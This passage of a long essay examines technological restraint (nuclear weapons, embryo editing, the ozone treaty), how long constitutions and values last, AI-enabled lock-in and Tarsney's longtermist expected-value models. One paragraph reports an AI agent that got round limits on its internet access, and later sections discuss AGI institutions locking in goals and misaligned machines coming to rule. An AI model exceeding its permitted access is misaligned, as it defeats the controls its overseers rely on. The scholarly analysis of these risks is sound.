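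Kennedy's warning, like Song's population forecast, was conditional, so the small number of nuclear-armed countries does not prove him wrong. He may still have overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb. Roughly thirty have at least explored building one, and the reasons many stopped are the best evidence of why the number stayed low.

The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, and both gave up their nuclear weapons programmes. This is fairly strong evidence that outside action worked. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons plans in the 1960s, partly because of cost and domestic opposition. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, so its disarmament owed much to events that no campaign against nuclear weapons controlled.

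The effect of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is also hard to measure. The treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them, in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. International inspectors check that these other members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. But the countries most willing to sign were often those that least wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, cheated and left. The treaty probably still helped by assuring its members that their neighbours were not secretly arming.

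The history of nuclear weapons fits only part of Dafoe's theory. Military competition made the strongest countries build nuclear weapons and keep them, and they still have about 12,000 warheads. But those countries also wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, and several of their allies accepted American protection instead of building their own. Competition can therefore limit a powerful technology to a few countries as well as spread it.

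Nuclear bombs are also relatively easy to monitor because they need rare materials and large factories. This may be one reason specialists have forecast their spread fairly well. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that they had overlooked much of Iraq's programme. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the attacks damaged Iran's ability to make highly enriched uranium but also caused inspectors to lose track of about 440 kilograms it already had.

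### Edited embryos

Editing an embryo's genes is much closer to what transhumanists have in mind, because the changes can pass to later generations. Scientists anticipated this, and the organisers of an international summit in December 2015 said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos, despite calls for restraint, and that twin girls had been born. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, by disabling the gene CCR5. Neither girl received the natural mutation he was trying to imitate, and doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. A third edited child was born the following year.

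The warnings failed to stop He Jiankui, but the reaction to his experiment seems to have discouraged others. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. A 2020 survey led by the philosopher Françoise Baylis found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. The United States has no criminal ban, but since 2015 Congress has used its yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

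No one has publicly confirmed another such birth. It is hard to know how much of this restraint is due to the rules, because doctors might choose to wait even without them. Editing can still cause unwanted changes to DNA, and most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing, but commercial interest is growing. That October a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not proceed until its research showed that editing was safe. Another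 American company, Manhattan Genomics, also wants to edit embryos to prevent disease.

Doctors may be able to avoid a national ban by working abroad. In 2016 an American doctor announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. The doctor had transferred the embryo in Mexico because American rules did not allow the procedure. National bans are therefore likely to delay heritable editing and keep it rare rather than prevent it permanently.

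On Dafoe's account, restraint has been easy so far because embryo editing offers no quick advantage. A country that edited embryos for higher intelligence this year would wait more than twenty years for its first edited engineers, even if it knew which genes to change. The pressure to abandon restraint would be much stronger if a safe treatment made adults obviously more capable and a rival country were already using it.

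### What makes restraint work

The ozone treaty had several advantages. Governments knew which chemicals caused the harm, and scientists could measure both the chemicals and the damage. Relatively few companies made most of the CFCs, and customers could use substitutes.

Some of these advantages came later. In the 1970s manufacturers had no good replacement for CFCs in refrigerators. They did much of the work to develop one because they expected regulation, so governments can sometimes act before a substitute exists. The substitute also doesn't have to be a technology. For South Korea, American protection was a substitute for building its own nuclear weapons.

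The number of producers matters most when a single violation would be disastrous. If each of five producers has an independent 90% chance of obeying a rule, there is a 59% chance that all of them will. With 50 producers, the chance is only 0.5%. But a few factories that secretly make CFCs only delay the ozone layer's recovery, so the Montreal Protocol could succeed without perfect obedience. Similarly, a clinic that breaks the rules on heritable editing may do terrible harm to its patients' children, but even 10,000 edited babies a year would be fewer than one in 10,000 of the world's births. A single self-spreading pathogen or superhuman AI, however, could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

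Attempts to restrain AI are still under way in 2026. An open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, and a September essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discussed the pace of its development. Developers have paused some work, mainly after their own systems did things they were not supposed to do. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. A few days later, six technology companies and President Trump signed a White House accord that promises internal controls and outside auditors, though the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Few companies can build the most advanced systems, which makes restraint easier,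 but they are competing for enormous revenues and their governments fear falling behind. In February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, which reflects the kind of pressure Dafoe describes. It is too early to say whether the pauses will change how AI develops or only delay it by a few weeks.

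Many human enhancements would be harder to restrain than CFCs because people disagree about whether longer lives or sharper minds would be harmful, and some effects would take decades to appear. Governments might do better with narrower rules, such as requiring clinics to report what happens to every gene-edited child. Such a rule would help people detect problems sooner, though it would not determine what humans become.

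## Whether chosen values and institutions can be made to last

A rule about gene-edited children can shape the distant future only if people keep obeying it or if its effects outlast it. National constitutions give some idea of how long rules survive, because their drafters usually want them to last and states have the power to enforce them.

### How long constitutions last

Constitutions last only 16 years on average, with averages of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America, according to the University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007). The figures come from a project comparing constitutions from around the world. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) find in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and argue that ambitious leaders are one of the main threats to them.

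Descriptions of their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), disagree about the median lifespan. The publisher says that only half of constitutions last more than nine years, while a research centre at Illinois gives Elkins and colleagues' figure as nineteen. A count of survivors helps to choose between them. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted, or 1.6%, had reached 100 years. If the yearly risk of replacement were constant, a median of nineteen years would mean that 2.6% reach 100, and a median of nine would mean that fewer than one in 2,000 do. Nineteen therefore fits better, especially as many of the 900 were too recent to have reached 100. But the risk isn't constant. Ginsburg says that constitutions suffer "a lot of infant mortality", so those that survive their first years may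 be unusually durable.

Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead should not rule the living. In 1789 he used mortality tables to work out that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later, and he proposed that every constitution should expire after 19 years.

Norway's constitution dates from 1814. Ginsburg and Melton think it has lasted because it is easy to change, and Elkins and colleagues argue more generally that good design can greatly reduce the risk of replacement. The cause is uncertain, since a peaceful country with well-behaved politicians will find it easier both to amend a constitution and to keep it. A constitution's age may also be a poor measure of its writers' influence. The men who wrote Norway's banned Jews from the country, and parliament removed the ban in 1851. Conversely, many of the Dominican Republic's rules outlived the constitutions that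 contained them. The country has had more than thirty constitutions, partly because for a long time it issued a new text whenever it amended the old one.

### Lasting effects that nobody chose

Some actions seem to have had effects for centuries without any institution to preserve them. Nunn (2008), in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, asks whether the countries that lost the most people are poorer today as a result. Shipping records show how many captives left each stretch of coast, and other documents list captives' ethnic identities, which indicate where inland they came from. By combining the two, Nunn estimated how many people slave traders took from each part of Africa between 1400 and 1900. He then compared countries using an equation of the form

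ln(income per person in 2000) = a + b × ln(slaves exported per square kilometre) + other factors

Most of his basic estimates of b are around −0.1. At that value, a country that lost twice as many people for its size has an income about 7% lower, and one that lost ten times as many, about 21% lower.

Nunn found that slave traders tended to take more people from densely settled, relatively prosperous areas. This is evidence against another explanation for the difference, that traders took more people from places that were already poor and have stayed poor. He also used each country's distance from the places that bought slaves, such as the Caribbean, to isolate differences in slave exports that were unrelated to its earlier wealth, and the estimated effect became larger. This method works only if those distances affect present incomes in no other way, which is hard to be sure of because they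 also affected later trade.

Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, went back much further to test an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. She argued that ploughing takes more upper-body strength than digging with a hoe, which gave men an advantage in farm work, and that societies that used the plough came to think of the home as a woman's place. Using records of more than 1,200 traditional societies, they estimated what share of each country's people had ancestors who ploughed. In countries where everyone had such ancestors, the share of women in the labour force in 2000 was roughly 12 to 15 percentage points lower than in otherwise similar countries where nobody did. They found a similar pattern among immigrants' children who grew up in the same country as one another, which suggests that families passed on the attitude itself.

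The economist Morgan Kelly doubts many findings of this kind because neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways and so are not independent evidence. Suppose that 50 countries form ten regions of five, and that the countries in each region have identical pasts and presents. A researcher who treats these as 50 independent cases, when there are really only ten, will understate the standard error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. An effect that appears to be four times its standard error, and therefore almost certain, is really only 1.8 times its standard error, which most journals would not count as significant.

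In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical cause in each with random numbers, generated so that nearby places got similar values. In many cases the random numbers explained the present better than the real history did. A year later, he applied simple corrections for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. These results are a serious problem for the whole method, but they don't show that the past has no lasting effects. The comparison of immigrants' children rules out some local explanations for the plough result, but their parents' home countries also cluster on the map.

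Even if both findings are correct, lasting effects like these are poor evidence that people can control the long run. Slave traders wanted money, and the first farmers to use a plough wanted to prepare a field. Neither group was trying to affect incomes or women's employment in the year 2000, and neither could have predicted which way the effect would go.

Some people have set out to make a lasting change and succeeded. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), cites Pope Innocent III, who in 1209 began a crusade to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. But several of the other attempts he describes failed. Mary I burned Protestants, and England was Protestant again soon after her death. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia, which is now overwhelmingly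 Buddhist. These cases are good evidence that rulers will try to make a society's beliefs permanent. They also suggest that rulers find it easier to destroy a small group's way of life than to establish their own permanently.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Technology could make it harder to preserve what people value, even if nobody sets out to destroy it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines uploaded minds that copy themselves and compete for work. An upload might rent an arithmetic module instead of learning arithmetic, then a language module, and finally a module that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that did everything themselves would gradually lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and complex economy with nobody conscious in it. In another of his scenarios, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work, because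 humour, love and play no longer help anyone to compete.

Bostrom argues that past progress is a poor reason to dismiss these scenarios. Most people do not try to have as many descendants as they can. A man who did would donate to sperm banks as often as possible. Human reproduction is also slow enough that the economy can grow faster than the population. Both conditions could fail for beings that can copy themselves in moments.

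How long an initial advantage lasts depends on how quickly generations pass. Suppose that beings with worthwhile lives start with 99% of all resources, and that the resources of their single-minded rivals grow 5% faster in each generation. The rivals catch up after about 94 generations. This takes more than two thousand years with human generations of 25 years, but less than two years if uploads produce a new generation every week.

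Bostrom thinks that trying to prevent this by stopping single-minded competitors from ever appearing would fail, because some people alive today would happily become such competitors and new combinations of mental abilities would have unpredictable effects. Only a completely static society could rule such competitors out. The alternative is to change what it takes to succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their own capacities. But a country that did this alone would fall behind those that did not, for the reasons Dafoe gives about military and economic competition. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine,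 a permanent alliance, or even a moral code that nearly everyone shares and enforces.

Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for assuming the bad scenarios will not happen, but he does not claim they are likely. He may overstate the need for a singleton. If territory is much easier to defend than to conquer, communities with worthwhile lives could keep what they have without one. Bostrom replies that their rivals would still take everything still unowned, including most of space. His argument is therefore more persuasive to someone who cares how much of the future goes well than to someone who wants some good lives to continue somewhere.

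A singleton that only protected a place for such lives would steer the future coarsely, though on an enormous scale, because it could leave the details of those lives open. But Bostrom warns that creating a singleton would also raise the risk of a permanent global regime that is oppressive.

### How AI might make lock-in possible

A singleton would still have to keep its goals from changing. Every past regime has depended on people who aged, disagreed and had to hand over power. Holden Karnofsky, who believes that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, called his case for this "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the case in much more detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply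 as a given human. They argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Writing has let people pass on ideas for thousands of years, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. The argument is that an institution could instead store a whole mind, either an uploaded human or an AI that had discussed the founders' wishes with them at length, and consult it whenever a new question came up.

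Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose that each copy of a given digit has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong at the same check is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400. With five copies it is about one in 100,000, and with seven about one in 3 million. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would need to keep the copies far apart, where one earthquake or meteor could not destroy them all.

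The institution would also need AGI systems that stayed loyal to its aims. These systems would not age, so no leader would have to choose an heir. It is unclear how much difference this alone would make. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Coups and revolutions also end regimes. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could avoid these because loyal machines could replace the soldiers and officials whose support every ruler has needed.

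Machines that learn might gradually change their goals too. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, have unchanged copies supervise those that had learned more, and let many copies vote on hard questions. If some argument kept changing the machines' values, the institution could forbid anyone to study it, and in the extreme it could halt all progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this part of their case than of the part about storage. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, and even their cautious estimate is at least 20%. These are estimates of what is feasible, and are much weaker evidence about whether anyone would do it.

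### From a few years to millions

A government could secure lasting power in stages. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a world government that can ensure it stays in power for ten years. It uses that time to secure the next 20 years, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether it works depends on how quickly the danger shrinks. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which add up to 10,230 years, and that chance keeps falling towards zero as more stages pass. If the government also halves the danger at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of surviving all of them, however many there are, is about 81%. Past regimes have often become more secure for a while, but none has kept reducing its risk in this way.

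MacAskill argues that the usual sources of change could run out. Once people have invented everything they can, no new invention will upset the balance of power. Rulers might live indefinitely. Parents and manufacturers could choose the values of the beings they create, so a dictator would not need to watch a population designed to adore him. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never give up a religion or a political party. Making values and institutions permanent would not necessarily require a world government. If star systems are very easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them forever, and the rules for dividing up space might matter for longer than any constitution has.

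MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with even chances of each. Learning something that moved the odds to 79:21 would cut the variance by a third but leave the outcome far from settled. The estimate is MacAskill's own judgment and doesn't come from a model, so it shows little more than how seriously one informed person takes the possibility.

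His essay and *AGI and Lock-in* both define lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the future. This definition includes extinction, and might include one country's victory over another, even if the winner's government later changed radically. Lock-in can also be unintended. For example, the slave trade may have made some countries poorer for centuries.

### Drift, rivals and copying errors

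In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) thinks that believers in lock-in overestimate how much immortality would help to preserve values. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can in principle live forever, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but it "consistently rots". He also finds it easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. Even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time, he adds, would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

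Firms and nations change partly because their members do. Finnveden and colleagues answer that resetting a machine to its original state would prevent this kind of change. Resetting answers the comparison with software less completely, because an old program often stops working when everything around it has changed, and restoring the original copy does not help. If the institution wakes a judge from 2100 to settle a dispute in 2500, the judge has to learn four centuries of history before it can understand the question, and what it learns might change its values. An institution can avoid this by preventing the world from changing, but then it must be strong enough to stop everyone else from changing it.

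The political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, disputes this last condition. *AGI and Lock-in* supposes that most of the world's great powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Schliesser finds it utopian to expect this while climate change is putting them under growing strain. Such an agreement does look unlikely, but there are other routes to lock-in. An AI-driven surge in research could turn one country's small lead into overwhelming power, as MacAskill expects, or two rivals could build machines to enforce a treaty between them. Hanson doubts there will be a sudden surge. If he is right, lock-in is much less likely, because most routes to it require someone to get far ahead.

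Faithful copying also preserves any mistakes in the founders' original instructions. Suppose the founders instruct their machines to preserve democracy, and a citizen later uploads herself and makes a million copies. The machines must decide whether she has one vote or a million and one, a question the founders may never have considered. Finnveden and colleagues would have the machines consult a stored mind, which MacAskill compares to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Madison and Hamilton had campaigned together for that constitution, but in 1791, only a few years later, Madison argued that it did not allow Congress to create a national bank and Hamilton argued that it did. In 1816, as president, Madison approved one. Their stored minds would have disagreed, and Madison's answer would have depended on the year his mind was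 stored.

Nobody yet knows how to make sure that an advanced AI has the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because a dominant institution could use slow, expensive and thoroughly tested machines without worrying about competitors. It would still have to worry about competitors until it became dominant, however. If people deploy AGI widely before solving the problem, Finnveden and colleagues think machines with other goals will probably end up ruling, and those goals might then last just as long.

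### Whether present people could choose what lasts

Even if values and institutions can be locked in, most people alive today may have no say in which ones. Those who held power at the decisive moment would choose, if anyone did. MacAskill speculates that the American founders may turn out to have steered the very long run, if the United States is first to build superhuman AI and then bases lasting institutions on their liberal ideals. Even then, the founders would have influenced the result, with a great deal of luck, but not controlled it. It would have depended on a contest over a technology they could not have imagined, and on later Americans abolishing slavery, which the original constitution protected.

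Precise control over the future is hard to achieve, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some set of values becomes permanent this century, a 5% chance that a particular movement chooses those values if this happens, and a 50% chance that its choice then has the intended effect. The movement has a 1% chance of getting the future it wants.

Coarse steering is less demanding. Suppose another movement campaigns for limits on the power of any single ruler, and thereby reduces the chance of a permanent world dictatorship from 10% to 9%. It has made a very important outcome less likely without having to decide how anybody should live in a million years. The movement does need to be right that dictatorship would be worse, and MacAskill gives plausible reasons for thinking so. People who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be cruel, and nobody can safely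 tell a dictator that he is wrong. The movement also needs to know which limits would work, and the short lives of most constitutions show how often written limits fail.

### Whether to bind later generations

In *Regulating Infinity*, Hanson (2014) treats intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and argues that fears about them are largely fears of descendants who grow faster and whose values change more easily. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz likewise describes Hanson's later conversations about AI as an attempt to place the fear of AI within a wider fear of the future and of changing values. On this view, the wish to fix the values of machines resembles the wish of many earlier generations to fix the values of their grandchildren. Those generations failed, and few people now regret it. Allenby's charge of temporal imperialism rests on similar examples.

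The comparison with past changes in values has a weakness, because everyone who held those values had a human body, human parents and a limited life. Posthumans and machines might lack all of these, so their values could move much further from ours than ours have from our ancestors'. A person can consistently be glad that nobody could make the morals of 1700 permanent and still worry about a future without conscious beings.

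Declining to choose may not be an option either. The philosopher Regina Rini (2015) points out that parents might one day alter genes that affect how readily a child trusts others or how strongly she favours her own ethnic group. This would influence which moral beliefs she found attractive, though it would not program any belief. Anyone who builds an artificial mind has to give it some dispositions. C. S. Lewis objected in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that a generation able to make its descendants what it pleased would hold power over everyone who came after it. His objection is strongest against changes that later generations cannot undo.

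MacAskill would therefore rather make nothing permanent. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes his book as saying that if lock-in is unavoidable, people should push for open-minded and exploratory values, but that removing the risk altogether would be even better. He accepts the paradox that people may have to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from making everything else permanent. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest an institution that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, could change.

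Hanson thinks this remedy could backfire, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations and protect centuries of debate would also be strong enough to end the debate. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than if competition between values were unregulated. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. Bostrom fears what unregulated competition would select. Both dangers are real, but there is no record of a singleton or a society of uploads with which to compare them.

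Germany has tried a modest version of the compromise. In 1933 its parliament used the constitution's amendment procedure to give Hitler the power to make laws alone. The constitution that West Germany adopted in 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the basic principle of human dignity. It also ceases to apply when the German people freely adopt another constitution. If machines enforced a constitution, later generations could replace it this way only if its authors had included such a provision.

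## Models of whether influence on the far future outlasts uncertainty

Most attempts to bind later generations fade or get reversed. But if the future is long enough, the few that last might matter more than everything else people do. Longtermism is the view that we should choose our actions mainly by their likely effects on the very distant future. One objection is that those effects are too hard to predict. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tests this objection by comparing two ways of giving away $1 million.

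### Two ways to spend a million dollars

One grant pays for public health in poor countries. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so $1 million would save about 333 lives. If each person gains 30 healthy years, the total is about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in good health. The other grant pays for work, such as research on pandemics from new pathogens, to prevent a catastrophe that would end civilisation. Tarsney counts only this second grant's effects more than 1,000 years from now.

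The catastrophe grant is worth a great deal only if its effect lasts. Tarsney uses the term "exogenous nullifying event" for a later event that wipes out the difference an earlier action made. If the grant saves civilisation but a war destroys civilisation in the year 5000, the benefit ends. It also ends if, without the grant, another intelligent species would have evolved by then and replaced humans. "Exogenous" means only that the choice of grant does not affect the chance of such an event.

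Tarsney thinks that ignorance limits our influence on the far future more than lack of power does. Someone who knew the exact chances of every outcome could write world leaders a book of instructions, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. People with power ignored Froggatt even though he was right about the cane toad, but he had no such proof.

### If the value stays the same each year

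Suppose that the grant has a probability p of making the difference between survival and extinction, and that survival is worth v QALYs a year. If nullifying events happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit in year t is then p × v × e^(−rt), and adding up all the years gives

expected value = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt = p × v / r

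where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The average wait for the first nullifying event is 1/r years. If r is 1% a year, the difference lasts 100 years on average, so the grant is worth 100 times its expected benefit in a single year.

Suppose, for illustration, that the grant has a one in a billion chance of saving a civilisation worth 8 billion QALYs a year, so p × v is 8 QALYs a year. If r is 1%, the grant is worth 800 QALYs, far less than the 10,000 from public health. If r is 0.01%, it is worth 80,000. The two grants are equally good when r is 0.08%, which means one nullifying event every 1,250 years on average.

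Constitutions illustrate a high rate, since their median life of 19 years corresponds to a constant risk of about 3.6% a year. If the effect of the invented grant disappeared that quickly, the grant would be worth only about 220 QALYs. Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because people can fairly easily undo a reform or later make the same one without help. If he is right, the effects of pursuing a broad aim such as survival would probably last longer than those of a detailed plan for how later people should live.

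Tarsney's own figures are much less favourable than the invented ones. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for the next thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. The $1 million buys about 20,000 of the 10 million billion hours of work in that period, so it raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. He sets v at 6 billion QALYs a year, roughly the present level. The catastrophe grant then beats public health only if nullifying events occur less often than about once in 83 million years. Tarsney thinks another intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that.

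He chose low figures to make the case for longtermism harder to establish. If p is one in ten billion, and future civilisation produces 100 times as much value each year as today's, the catastrophe grant is the better choice whenever r is below about 0.6% a year.

### If civilisation spreads

Tarsney's other model assumes that our descendants start settling other stars in 1,000 years and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The average star supports 300 million people. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so if stars are evenly spread, the value in year t is k × t³ for some constant k. The expected value is then

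p × k × ∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6 × p × k / r⁴

The r⁴ comes from substituting u = rt, which turns t³ dt into u³ du / r⁴. The integral of u³e^(−u) from zero to infinity is 6. A tenfold fall in r makes the steady grant ten times as valuable and this one 10,000 times as valuable.

The full model also includes the value of life on Earth and the scarcity of stars outside the Milky Way. These are Tarsney's results for both models, converted to QALYs. The public health grant is worth 10,000 QALYs.

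| Nullifying events per year | Value if civilisation stays on Earth | Value if it spreads among the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 120 | 470 billion |

If civilisation spreads, the two grants are equally good when r is about 0.0135% a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds it plausible, but not obvious, that the true rate is lower. He is reasonably confident that r is below 1% a year, and sees no clear reason to rule out rates so low that they hardly matter over the life of the universe.

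Even where the catastrophe grant is easily the better option, most of its benefit may come fairly soon by astronomical standards. At a rate of one in 100,000, nearly all of it comes within about a million years. Tarsney therefore suggests that longtermists may have reason to think in thousands or millions of years, but not in billions or trillions.

### Not knowing the rate

Nobody knows r, and a single best guess is as misleading here as it is for the yearly risk of a disaster. Return to the invented grant that yields 8 QALYs a year, and suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 1% and a 1% chance that it is 0.01%. The average rate is about 0.99%, which would make the grant worth about 808 QALYs. But the correct method is to average the values, which gives

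0.99 × 800 + 0.01 × 80,000 = 1,592

The unlikely low rate accounts for just over half of the total. The effect is far stronger if value grows with the cube of time, because a rate 100 times lower makes the grant 100 million times as valuable. Even a one in a million chance of the lower rate would then contribute 100 times as much to the total as the near certainty of the higher one.

The lowest rates account for most of the grant's expected value, even if they are given only a small probability, because only they leave much of the effect intact after a long time. After 1,000 years, the chance that nothing has nullified the effect is about one in 22,000 if r is 1%, but 90% if r is 0.01%. This is not evidence that the true rate is low.

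Tarsney argues that some probabilities would be overconfident, though he doesn't specify a full range of them for r. He thinks people should give at least a one in 1,000 chance that civilisation will spread through space if it survives the next thousand years, and, if it does spread, at least a one in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or lower. With his other figures unchanged, these two minimums make the catastrophe grant worth at least 474,000 QALYs.

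Tarsney gets even larger numbers by considering posthuman minds. Bostrom estimated that computers running on the energy of an average star could support 10²⁵ simulated lives as good as happy human ones. Tarsney gives this scenario, too, at least a one in a million chance if civilisation spreads. A reviewer suggested that the right probability might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case the scenario would add practically nothing. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, but admits that the evidence does not settle the matter.

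### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if we should always choose whatever has the highest expected value. But a donor who followed his figures might leave 333 people to die in exchange for a one in 50 trillion chance of affecting the far future at all. Much of the expected value also depends on other unlikely assumptions, such as very fast settlement of space. Tarsney says the combined probability could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

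Philosophers call such choices "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Tarsney suggests measuring how Pascalian a choice is by how much probability one must ignore, from the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, before the ranking of the options changes. On more optimistic figures for the catastrophe grant, that probability might be 10⁻⁸ or more, which is less troubling. He considers the choice between his two grants borderline even on his own theory of when people may ignore small probabilities.

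Another reason for distrust is that nobody has tested whether people can judge probabilities this small. The public's estimates of extinction risk differed about a millionfold depending on whether they were expressed as odds or percentages, and an error of that size in p would reverse many comparisons between the two grants. Tarsney mentions a published estimate that implies a p five million times higher than his.

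### Whether an effect is good or bad

In Tarsney's model, p is the chance of survival with the grant minus the chance without it, so it could be negative. He assumes it is positive, because nobody would knowingly choose a grant that made extinction more likely. If a donor unknowingly chooses such a grant, a longer and larger future makes the mistake worse.

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are clueless about nearly all the consequences of what we do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his reasoning. Many important actions and a great many trivial ones affect who will later exist. Those people's actions affect who exists after them, and so on, in ways nobody can trace. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. In Lenman's example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out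 to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. A later post, also called *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, replies that unforeseeable consequences might matter enormously without changing which action has the higher expected value. *Clues for consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better results than others, so we can have reason to follow them without knowing how each case will turn out.

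Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts that we cannot know which of two actions will turn out better. If she helps an old woman across the road, she will slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a different child that day as a result. She rejects the idea that such effects die away like ripples on a pond. They don't reliably cancel out either. If an action has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the total will typically be about 100 times as large as any one of them.

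But we can still choose by expected value. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might not helping her, and we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. These possibilities cancel out, so we can compare the two choices by their foreseeable effects. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance "simple cluelessness" and thinks it is harmless.

Her reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. This principle can lead to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, we might give a 50% chance that it is red, because it either is or isn't, or a 10% chance, because red is one of ten colours we have listed. Greaves concedes that nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but thinks it clearly applies when every story about one action's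 effects has an exact counterpart for the other action. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between these cases and the harder ones that she calls "complex".

In cases of complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to expect an action's indirect effects to be good and different reasons to expect them to be bad, with no clear way to weigh them. In Greaves's example, giving people bednets saves children from malaria but also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments don't mirror each other, so we have no reason to assume that they balance. Research on life extension raises a similar problem, because it could help dictators too.

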